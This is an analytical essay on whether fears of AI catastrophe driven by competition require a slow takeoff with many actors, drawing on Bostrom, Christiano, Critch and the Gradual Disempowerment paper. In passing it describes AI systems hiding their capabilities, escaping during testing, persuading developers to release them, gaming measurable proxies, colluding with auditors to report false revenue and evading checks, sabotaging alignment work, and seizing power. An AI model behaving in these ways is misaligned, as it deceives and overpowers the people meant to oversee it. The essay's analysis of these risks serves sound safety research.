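# Do coordination-centred views of AI risk depend on a gradual takeoff with many actors?

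## What takeoff speed, polarity and structural risk mean

Some researchers who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe think most of the danger comes from competition, with firms and states racing one another, cutting corners and handing decisions to machines because their rivals do. Others think most of it comes from the difficulty of alignment, the technical problem of building an AI system that reliably pursues what its makers intend. How much competition adds to the danger seems to depend on the way advanced AI arrives.

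Suppose that ten firms of about equal strength automate the world economy over a decade. Any firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to firms that don't, so all ten leave fewer and fewer people in charge. Regulators have years to step in, but the firms have every reason to delay them. Now suppose instead that one firm's AI begins to improve itself and within months surpasses everything its rivals have. Competition then no longer puts pressure on anyone, and what happens next depends on what that one system does and who controls it. The case for fearing competition is obvious in the ten-firm future but much less so in the one-firm future.

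These two futures differ in how long the change takes, how smoothly it goes and how many actors take part. Writers on AI have often used the single word "takeoff" for all three.

### How fast a takeoff is

A takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He chose these classes based on what people could do in the time available. In a slow takeoff, they would have time to train experts, negotiate treaties and design ways to enforce them. In a moderate one, they could adapt existing institutions to the new problem but would not have time to build new ones. In a fast one, they could do little beyond what they had prepared in advance. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable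 but did not rule it out.

Bostrom's boundaries never became standard. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count a takeoff of months as fast and one of years as slow. They would therefore call a three-year takeoff slow, while Bostrom would call it moderate. It is convenient to draw the line at about one year, so that a fast takeoff lasts from days to about a year and a gradual (or slow) one takes years or decades.

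In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test that avoids having to say when an AI counts as human-level. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because such a takeoff includes a stretch of growth at more than six times the present rate, followed by even faster growth. Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that world output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is a little under 3 percent growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year.

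Few historical cases would fail the test. In a note for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for every time that world output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. He found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, where the records are thin. The Industrial Revolution is not on his list, so it was slow by this measure.

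A takeoff can pass as slow and still surprise nearly everyone. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple model in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour and AI output triples every year. Total output is the sum of what people and AI produce:

- In the year when AI output climbs from one times human output to three times, the total goes from two units to four. That is the first doubling within a year.
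- Four years before that climb began, AI output stood at 1/81 of its later level, or about 1 percent of human output. Over those four years the total went from roughly one unit to two, and ordinary growth in human output closes the small gap to a full doubling.

So the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, but the economy would have had almost no AI in it at the start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for a sudden takeoff since at least 2008, rejects output as a yardstick. In an exchange with Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, so that a boom never shows up in the statistics. Alexander gives two reasons why output might lag behind ability: regulators can hold back useful products for years, and a deceptive AI might hide how capable it is. The objection is a good one about measurement, and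 it is the reason to use the distinction in the slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* between capabilities takeoff speed (the rate at which AI improves) and impact takeoff speed (the rate at which its effect on the world grows). Capability growth limits how long people have to act, while impact growth has more to do with whether they notice that they should.

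### Continuity and the number of actors

Christiano's essay opens by contrasting a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread much more widely. That contrast combines three properties that need not occur together.

Continuous progress is progress without sudden jumps off the earlier trend, and it can be very quick. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but when it later rises from 66 to 200 at the same rate, society changes completely within a year. The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term* criticises the term for causing confusion on this point. Its author had long taken "slow" to mean slow in calendar time, and weakly expects smooth takeoffs to be shorter on average than abrupt ones.

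Polarity is the number of actors that hold comparable power. A world is unipolar if one actor dominates and multipolar if several are roughly matched. A world's polarity can depend on whether the actors counted are developers, states or AI systems, because one state may be home to all the leading developers and one developer may run many AI systems.

Takeoff speed can affect polarity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is more likely to end with many powerful actors, because developers would license out copies of their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. Bostrom notes that in past races for strategically important technology, the runner-up has typically trailed by a few months to a few years. He concludes that a takeoff lasting days would end before a second project began its own, while several projects would almost certainly go through a takeoff lasting decades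 at the same time.

Bostrom thinks a takeoff of intermediate speed could produce either one dominant project or several comparable ones. Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still not finish as equals. Suppose a takeoff lasts one year and the leader starts six months ahead. Each project needs nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower, which started in month 6, reaches its crossover only in month 15. The six-month lead becomes overwhelming without a jump in either project's progress, because progress is fastest at the end of a takeoff.

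Christiano thought the dispute over takeoff was mostly about the period before anyone builds powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability or better. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. As he saw it, his opponents pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to win. The disagreement matters for competition because, on Christiano's view, AI will already have disrupted markets, armies and ministries when the most dangerous systems appear. On the other view, hardly anyone outside the leading laboratories will have had reason to compete over AI by then.

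### Speed against polarity

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, opens *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* with a table that sorts scenarios by takeoff speed and polarity. A robust agent-agnostic process is his term for a process that doesn't depend on which agents carry out its steps, and that keeps running if someone removes or diverts one of them. Critch fills in only the multipolar half of the table and marks both unipolar cells as outside his subject. Examples for those two cells come from *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's personal wiki.

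| | One dominant actor | Several comparable actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Kokotajlo: AI changes the world well before the end and progress has no sudden jump, yet one project turns its lead into dominance | Critch's "Production Web": automated companies gradually push people out of the economy |
| **Fast takeoff** | Yudkowsky: one project's AI leaps past everyone while the world still looks normal | Critch's fast stories: several AI-equipped powers, and a disaster that no single one of them causes |

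A slow takeoff with a single winner is the easiest combination to overlook, because people usually pair "slow" with "many". Rice finds it a little strange, saying that a project with that kind of advantage could probably open up a sudden capability gap soon after winning anyway. Even if that is true, the gap would come after the win and so couldn't explain it. Gradual progress alone therefore doesn't imply that many actors will remain at the end.

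The table also helps check what Critch claims. He holds that the processes he describes can arise however fast the agents carrying them out are, and he asks readers not to dwell on speed. The table doesn't cover a world with one dominant power. A view can therefore be independent of takeoff speed and still require several actors.

### What it means to win

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The holder might not do so, but if it suppresses its rivals, it creates what he calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. His essay *What is a Singleton?* lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine among the possible forms, and *Superintelligence* adds a strong set of self-enforcing global norms. All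 of these would be able to solve every major global coordination problem.

Under that last condition, a treaty among the governments behind our ten firms would count as a singleton if it bound them all and was effectively enforced. A singleton can therefore result from successful coordination as well as from one firm's victory.

What counts as a decisive advantage also depends on the state of the world at the time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler of the world may need to be safe from attack as well as able to attack. Several powers could therefore each be able to destroy the world without any of them being able to dominate it. Such a world would be multipolar and extremely dangerous,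 however fast the takeoff that produced it.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) is the standard statement of the idea that competition itself can be a source of risk. They observed that most analysts sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse happens when a person uses a system unethically, such as to automate phishing. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the faulty system or the malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to consider earlier causes too, which they called structure, meaning the environment and incentives under which people build and use the technology.

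Their working criterion is whether the risk would have fallen much if one agent had behaved differently. If not, they look for the cause in the situation, much as one might ask what made a slope steep enough for an avalanche rather than which skier set it off. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as their designers intended, but interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On a prominent but disputed reading, this helped to start the war and widen it.

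AI can change a structure in the same way. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. The resulting war could be fought without any AI weapons.

Structure also shapes AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They did so because an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash was an accident with structural causes, only some of which came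 from the market. Engineers could fear losing their project to a new boss even in a company with no competitors.

People use "structural" in different ways. Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, takes the word to suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criterion is more useful here because it does not involve blame. One can hold Uber's engineers responsible and still think that other engineers in their place would have done the same.

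### What a coordination-centred view claims

Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked only that analysts consider structural causes of risk alongside accident and misuse. A coordination-centred view goes further, holding that AI catastrophe would come mainly from competition and failed coordination, and only secondarily from the technical difficulty of alignment. Someone who holds this view can think alignment is hard but denies that solving it would remove most of the danger, because desperate competitors with obedient AI systems could still produce a result that none of them wanted. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one system or one company would not stop the processes he describes, and might even be harder than changing the structure around them.

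Competition could do damage while advanced AI is being built, when it is deployed, or after someone has won, so it helps to ask about each stage separately whether a coordination-centred view needs a gradual takeoff with many actors.

Competition can matter at any takeoff speed while developers are still building AI, so even a future dominated by one firm may have begun with a race. The firm that is about to pull ahead of everyone does not know it yet. If its managers believe that a competitor is six months behind, they have a reason to skip tests that would take seven months, even if they are wrong about the competitor.

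Deployment looks far more sensitive to takeoff speed. In the ten-firm future, most of the harm happens during deployment, as one company after another takes people out of its decisions. This requires many adopters and enough time for each to respond to the others. A takeoff of months might not leave enough time, but that depends on who is competing. People who respond to one another's moves through quarterly budgets need years, while AI systems that negotiate among themselves might need days.

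After a takeoff, the number of actors matters more than how fast it happened. A true singleton ends competition between world powers by definition. But a developer with a decisive advantage may hesitate to use it, and its rivals may act out of fear that it will. There may also be no winner for a long time. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, allows that a multipolar world could remain stable or could produce a singleton later, in which case the contest to become the winner would outlast the takeoff. Even a sole winner would still be an organisation (or a population of AI systems) with internal careers, factions and deadlines, vulnerable to the kind of pressure that led Uber's engineers to switch off a brake.

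## The view that catastrophe through competition needs slow progress and many actors

Competition does its damage over repeated rounds. One firm drops a safety review, its rivals notice and drop theirs, and the following year the first firm looks for something else to drop. If a single AI system overtook everyone before the first round was complete, competition could hardly have caused the catastrophe. So anyone who mainly fears competition seems to be assuming slow progress and many actors, whether or not they say so.

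At its strongest, the argument has five steps:

1. A structural failure comes about through many choices by many actors, each responding to what the others did before.
2. Every round of responses takes time, because people have to notice what a competitor has done, decide what to do about it and then do it.
3. In a fast takeoff by one system, that system gains a decisive strategic advantage before rivals or governments can get through more than a round or two.
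4. From then on, nothing the others choose affects the outcome.
5. The outcome therefore turns on what the system pursues, and so on whether its makers aligned it.

According to this argument, a treaty on how firms may deploy AI would do very little in a fast takeoff, because nobody would get to make the choices it restricts.

The steps are consistent, but they rule out catastrophe through competition only in a fast takeoff with one dominant actor. They therefore show that such a catastrophe needs at least one of slow progress and many actors, while the usual claim is that it needs both. To support that claim, one would have to add that several actors in a fast takeoff could not respond to one another quickly enough. This is plausible for boards and parliaments but much less so for AI systems. One would also have to show that competition does no serious harm during a slow takeoff that ends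 with a single winner.

### The single-system scenario

Yudkowsky and Bostrom popularised the scenario in which one system leaves everyone else behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarises it as one AI, built by one project, that goes through an intelligence explosion by itself and so gains a decisive strategic advantage. He brings it up because he has often heard people call it very unrealistic.

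Once one project's system has overtaken people at every intellectual task, its developers may release it for profit, it may persuade them to release it, or it may escape during testing. The system has to take control starting with almost none, because nobody has yet given AI systems factories or armies to run.

Bostrom's reason for expecting such speed is a simple ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to one chapter of his book, gives as follows:

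rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is for that effort to succeed. After the crossover, the point at which the system does most of this work itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Unless recalcitrance rises just as fast, growth accelerates and a rival can no longer keep up by hiring more staff.

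The guide's author doubts that a project would reach the crossover so easily. Suppose Google made finding things on the internet 10 percent faster. If its employees spend half a percent of their working hours on searches, the company saves about 0.05 percent of its time, and its next improvements come 1.0005 times as fast. A project would have to supply a large share of its own inputs for this feedback to have much effect. This doubt is serious, but the dependence argument needs only the conditional claim that if one system did take off like this, its developer's rivals would have no time to respond.

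Bostrom had already argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the danger would then lie in a superintelligence's original motivations. Its designers specify these, and they are crucial because the system may become unstoppably powerful. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of his later book's central argument, includes two claims that support the same concern. It says that an early superintelligence could bring any resource on earth under its control, including people, and that a system's level of intelligence does not determine its ultimate goals. Both claims could be true with only one AI developer.

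Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, argued that Bostrom's case needs a discontinuous jump in capability at three points. Without one, a single system would struggle to gain a decisive strategic advantage, developers could work on alignment by trial and error, and weaker systems would probably give themselves away before a stronger one could turn on its makers. Adamczewski thought the worry that competition will erode what people value did not crucially rely on a jump. He added that its proponents had worked it out in less detail, and that risks of this sort are rarely existential in scale.

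So on his analysis, the single-system argument is the one that depends on a particular kind of takeoff. This makes the claim that catastrophe through competition needs slow progress harder to defend, though it does not refute that claim. An argument that can do without a sudden jump may still hold if one happens. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* plays down the contrast further, treating the newer arguments as a loss of confidence in discontinuous takeoff rather than a change in basic assumptions.

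The philosopher Vredenburgh discusses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the chance of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and it comes from agents with centralised control over the means of causing such an event, as with nuclear weapons. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms. In these terms, the dependence argument is that a fast takeoff by one system leaves no time for anything to accumulate.

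### What it would mean for work on AI risk

If the argument is right, takeoff speed should change what people worried about AI catastrophe work on. One alignment researcher argued this in 2022, after realising that he still pictured a fast takeoff even though he had mostly stopped expecting one.

In a fast takeoff, he argued, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is already, so people who are already worried will do most of the alignment research that is ever done. Their job is to solve a technical problem. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems show many of the same faults first, and companies assign large numbers of engineers to fix them. The worried researchers' job is then to predict which faults those engineers will miss or fix too late. He gave the example of using existing AI systems to help people evaluate new ones. He had once thought of this as a special proposal from alignment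 researchers, but had come to expect every developer to do a simple version of it routinely.

Under a slow takeoff, the choice of a technical project thus depends partly on how researchers expect companies to behave, including how careful they expect them to be when in a hurry. The coordination problem therefore affects alignment research as well.

Another researcher replied that the danger might never become obvious, whether progress was fast or slow. Companies fix the faults that customers can see, and if they train a system on human approval, they reward it for hiding faults as well as for avoiding them. The first researcher pointed to Facebook's news feed, which people could tell was optimised for clicks in a way they disliked. His critic thought the same case supported the opposite conclusion, because Facebook responded to the complaints by changing what the feed optimised, but the harms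 that users did not notice or did not trace to the feed remained.

If the critic is right, companies will have to make many more decisions during a long takeoff without having much better information. That should worry anyone who fears competition, because firms would spend years competing to deploy systems whose worst faults none of them could see.

### Why nobody stops

With a slow takeoff, it is hard to explain why nobody would call a halt as AI goes wrong in public over several years. Researchers who compared seven published stories of AI takeover found that the slow and fast stories differ most on this point. In a fast story, progress is so rapid that people have no time to respond. Anyone telling a slow story must instead assume that people have time to respond but do so badly for years.

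The comparison uses four characteristics:

- crucial decisions, meaning the identifiable human choices without which the takeover would not happen;
- competitive pressure, or how strong the incentives are to keep deploying AI despite the danger;
- the capability that AI systems need in order to take over;
- how far alignment yields to incremental fixes, in which developers correct faults one by one as they turn up.

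Four of the seven stories are enough to show the pattern: the single-system scenario, Critch's "Production Web", Kokotajlo's slow takeoff with one winner, and the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In Christiano's story, society hands more and more work to AI systems that pursue measurable proxies for what people want, such as a fall in reported crime.

| | Crucial decisions | Competitive pressure | Capability needed for takeover | Effect of incremental fixes |
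|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single system** | Build it, and perhaps release it | Possibly a race beforehand; little role after release | Enough to overpower the world from almost nothing | Irrelevant, because there is no time for them |
| **Christiano, part 1** | Build AI, automate widely, respond poorly to warning signs | Incentives to keep deploying, with some pressure to fix small errors | None, because people hand over control | Moderate |
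| **Critch's "Production Web"** | As in Christiano's story, but also respond poorly to small disasters | Strong incentives to keep deploying, with no real pressure to fix small errors | Enough to win from a strong position in the economy | Similar to Christiano's story |
| **Kokotajlo's single winner** | Build AI, then concentrate research in one project until it has a strong lead | A race between projects | Enough to win with the leading project's resources | Too weak for whatever the project tries during testing |

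The weaker the competition and the better the decisions, the more capable and harder to correct the AI systems have to be for disaster to follow. Christiano's systems don't need to be able to seize power because people give it to them, but the single system has to defeat everyone because it frightens people into opposing it before it has acquired anything.

A slow takeoff is most dangerous when fixes work at first but later fail. Each fix works well enough to justify deploying more AI, until the systems become too capable for the next one to work. If fixes always worked, there would be no disaster, and if they never worked, accidents would accumulate early and might persuade governments to stop development.

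It is debatable whether people would respond badly for years. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks a slow-moving catastrophe would be so unusually harmful that efforts to prevent it should get unusual support. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union did not use them in every war where they might have gained a temporary advantage. Joe Carlsmith, who has written about AI systems that seek power, finds climate change a sobering comparison. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse more than 30 years later.

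Which comparison fits better probably depends on how quickly the harm follows the decision and on who suffers it. A company whose AI ruined its own business within a week would switch it off. If the AI brought record profits while slowly weakening public control of the economy, the company would not have that reason to switch it off. A single dangerous step is also easier to check than a long run of slightly risky ones. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and judged a self-sustaining reaction unlikely. When an economy is automated one department at a time, there is no single point at which to make a similar check.

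The comparison of competitive pressure in the seven stories is based on their plots, so it does not show that the pressure will be strong. Companies in the "Production Web" carry on through obvious disasters, so the pressure on them must be very great. In another of Christiano's stories, a factory's AI colludes with its auditors to report revenue that never existed, people add better checks, and the systems later find ways round those too. The researchers first inferred that competition must be somewhat stronger in this story than in the Christiano story above, because people press on despite plainer warnings. In a follow-up, they inferred that it must be weaker, because people put so much joint effort into repairs. Both inferences are reasonable, which suggests that the stories are poor evidence about how strong the pressure would be.

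A bad response could also have causes other than competition. Firms that profit from AI can afford to lobby against regulation, even if they have no serious rival. People may also be unsure whether anything is wrong, especially if incomes and other measured outcomes are improving. So a slow takeoff gives competition time to do harm, but someone who expects a slow takeoff still has to argue that competition would be the main reason people fail to stop.

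### Building, deployment and the aftermath

The dependence argument is strongest for deployment. If one system takes control soon after its release, no other company has to decide whether to match it. The argument does not extend to a fast takeoff with several systems. In Critch's "Flash Economy", someone leaks or shares the crucial breakthrough before one group can monopolise it, and several AI systems become superintelligent within months. They bring a boom in the first year, and by the second, any state that tries to slow them down falls behind economically. Competition matters a great deal in that story, but only if the breakthrough spreads quickly enough.

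The argument is much weaker at the building stage. The researchers who compared the seven stories grant that a race may explain why a developer built the single system at all and why it skimped on safety. According to the argument, the outcome depends entirely on whether the makers aligned their system, but that may depend on how much time they thought they had to work on it. If a firm skipped tests because it feared a close rival, competition contributed to the catastrophe before the takeoff began, however quickly the system then took over. The cause is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test if another firm in the same position would have done the same.

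Bostrom did not think his scenario excluded this. *Superintelligence 28 collaboration*, a later instalment of the reading group, discusses the model of a race between developers that he presents in the same book. A commenter on Adamczewski's piece observed that fear of an arms race assumes that people expect sudden gains in capability to reward whoever moves first. If that is right, belief in a fast takeoff makes competition worse while developers are still building, even if the takeoff turns out to be slow.

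How much a race matters at this stage depends on how hard alignment is. Hurrying makes little difference if alignment is so easy that a hurried team would succeed, or so hard that a patient team would fail too. On one account of Yudkowsky's view, humanity would fail even with a ten-year pause and human-level AI to help with the research. Someone who believes that can consistently treat competition as secondary during building too, but because of the difficulty of alignment rather than the speed of takeoff.

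After the takeoff, the number of actors matters more than the speed, so the fourth step of the argument can hold even if progress was slow. In Kokotajlo's story, once the leading project can defeat humanity and all rival AI systems, it no longer matters whether the rivals are aligned.

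## The view that gradual change is enough for humans to lose control

Some people who fear competition readily accept that they are describing slow progress and many actors, because they expect both. They think humans could lose control of their societies even if AI improves steadily, no company leaps ahead and no AI system plots a takeover.

### Getting what people can measure

The best-known early version of this view is part 1 of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Christiano expects machine learning to become much better at winning votes than at helping voters think, because it is largely a way of trying many things and repeating what works. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work, but helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society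 he hopes for requires understanding the question, because there is no similar measure of success.

A city that wants less crime might train its AI to lower reported crime. One reader of the essay pointed out that the system could do this by making the report form longer. People would soon notice and forbid that trick, but the system would try many more until it found one they missed. Christiano thinks these fixes would work for a while but eventually become too complicated for people. People would then automate the fixes, and would need some measure to judge the automated fixes too. By then millions of systems would be pursuing simple goals, and any large reform would interfere with those goals.

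Nobody could name the day people lost control. People would be growing richer, and well-informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' aims were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people could not simply change everything back later, because the combined system would be far more powerful than they were and almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AIs, would oppose the change.

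Christiano's story is only partly about coordination. It describes what happens if developers fail at alignment. Competition helps explain why they deploy the misaligned systems anyway, but better alignment would remove the main problem.

He also doesn't think the failure needs a slow takeoff. He expects these problems to be worse if progress is fast, and says that in a fast enough takeoff much the same thing would happen inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. He later told a reader that the stage he describes might be brief, and that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048.

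### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder claim that humans could lose control even if each AI system did what its operator asked. Its argument starts from the idea that governments, markets and cultures treat people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through actions such as voting, striking and boycotting, but more because none of these institutions can run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

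On this view, people would lose control of the economy as they lose their wages. Labour has earned about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of that output. Firms pay people to produce things, and those people influence what gets produced through what they buy. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want.

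Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that wanted skilled workers and a willing army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, to show what happens when a government needs its citizens less. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and ordinary people play a smaller part in politics. This is suggestive evidence at best, since an oil state still depends on human soldiers and clerks, and nobody has observed a state that needs neither.

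The argument about culture draws on evolutionary biology. Some ideas, such as recipes and currency, spread from person to person because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses, but an idea that ruins a community tends to disappear with that community. If AI systems could create and pass on ideas themselves, a ruinous idea could persist even after the people it harmed were gone.

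They give "Sydney" as an early and nearly harmless example of an idea that spreads easily among machines. Sydney was the volatile, sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users published their conversations with it, which ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

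### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over nearly all kinds of mental work, including the decisions about what to do that tools like calculators leave to people. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose to firms that didn't, much as in Critch's "Production Web", and governments would feel similar pressure from rival states. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, making themselves easier to replace.

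This could look like good news for some time. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before automation is complete. Even after that, people might live comfortably while directing a shrinking share of the economy, which in the paper's terms is relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

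The connections that might let healthy institutions correct failing ones, as when governments regulate markets or voters discipline governments, can also spread failure from one institution to another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both law and public attitudes.

Repairs can also create new weaknesses. Suppose AI takes most jobs and a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on payments from a government that is no longer funded by their taxes. If the government also regulates manipulative AI content, it gains power over what voters read. Giving voters more direct control of the government would give any content that had manipulated them more influence over its decisions.

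### Which parts need gradual change

Kulveit and colleagues grant gradual progress for the sake of argument. They argue that people could lose their influence even without a jump in AI's abilities, which doesn't mean that the loss requires slow progress.

Most of this view's premises don't depend on how fast AI arrives. The premise that governments look after people because they need them could be true whether AI arrives over 20 years or one, and so could the premise that AI will do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. If a company released such an AI tomorrow and every employer adopted it within a year, governments would lose their reason to invest in workers sooner, and workers would have less time to organise.

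Gradual disempowerment takes time because firms have to reorganise, legislatures have to change laws, and people have to get used to relying on machines. These changes take years when humans make them, though perhaps much less once AI runs the institutions. The process also requires that nothing faster happens first. If a single system seized power within a few months, there would be no time for a decade without wages to affect democracy. A fast takeoff by one system would therefore pre-empt gradual disempowerment without showing that the argument for it was wrong.

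It is harder to settle whether the argument needs many actors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk. That label fits the race among firms to adopt AI better than it fits the relation between a government and its citizens. A single world government with AI soldiers and AI taxpayers would need its people no more than ten rival governments would need theirs. Without rivals, it would be free to treat them generously, but they would have little means of making it do so.

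Rivalry matters most in explaining why the people at the top would lose control. A ruler with obedient AI and no competitors has no obvious reason to give up control, so the claim that *all* humans would lose it seems to need several competing powers or some failure of alignment.

### Whether owners would keep control

Davidson (2025) presses this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls rough notes. He accepts that wages would disappear, but argues that all income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push their pay down to subsistence because anyone could copy them, and governments could tax whatever remained at more than 50 percent. He also sees no competitive reason to let AI own property, because an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits.

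On this account, most people lose power but a few keep a great deal of it, which Davidson would call a concentration of power. He thinks all humans could lose power even if technical alignment is solved, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not guarantee power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost ground to entrepreneurs. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, added the example of kings who had once owned everything and ended up as figureheads, in an interview with Robert Wiblin. A critic answered that kings gave way peacefully only after other kings had been executed. The equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries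 by force and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to an ordinary takeover story.

The aristocracy is also an awkward precedent, because it lost power to other people. It shows that today's landlords and shareholders could lose power to the owners of AI companies, but those owners would still be human. For them to lose power too, AI systems would have to acquire property of their own or manage their owners' property badly without the owners noticing. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may not be able to oversee AI closely, because it would act too fast and on too large a scale. Bad management could then go unnoticed. But an AI that took advantage of poor oversight would be at least mildly misaligned, so the argument would again rest partly on a technical failure.

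The case for most people losing influence is much stronger. It needs only the premise that states and companies won't care about people if they don't need them. *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, by Collins, summarises the premise of Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) this way. It may matter little to the majority whether a few thousand owners remain in charge.

### Whether AI would protect its users

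If alignment succeeds, people should be able to ask an AI where things are heading and get an honest answer. Davidson finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the top AI companies could then lose power. Their AI assistants would warn them. These leaders would be few enough to negotiate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Ordinary citizens could also have AI representatives to bargain and lobby for them.

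Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommended developing such representatives, but in a later post, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that they would not be enough. Companies and governments would have representatives too, and could pay for better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but they are human and she may outsmart them. Kulveit expects her to lose if she sends a cheap model against the company's most expensive one.

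Kulveit also expects large organisations to gain more from AI than individuals do. Companies now lose information as it passes between employees, but AI systems built to serve one company could share everything. Citizens' AI representatives would have to reach agreement among millions of people who want different things. He concludes that representatives would help somewhat, but that people also need a state committed to empowering its citizens. One reader suggested a government-run assembly in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI. That would remove the inequality between representatives, but probably only a government committed to empowering its citizens would set it up.

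A warning alone would also not be enough. An AI assistant might conclude that only sweeping government reform could help, then decline to assist because its overseers answer to that government.

Another of the paper's authors says he is unsure, and that the answer depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent together. He compares people to monkeys who own a valuable forest beside a city and have honest human advocates. The advocates understand the situation fully, but developers and tax collectors keep raising the cost of staying. Eventually, even the monkeys with index funds sell their land and spend the proceeds on rent.

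Experiments could test part of this. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain with one another, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of funds. Until someone runs such experiments, confidence either way rests mostly on analogy.

### Whether people would resist

A slow decline also gives people time to act. Davidson thinks they will understand the problem much better once it has begun, and suggests leaving much of the work until then. He adds that mild misalignment might not last, because millions of AI systems thinking more than 100 times as fast as people could spend years improving alignment. They would make steady progress unless they were too misaligned to do so. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be AI that seeks power. If they had no motive to help, Davidson thinks people would probably notice, though he allows that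 mild misalignment might persist.

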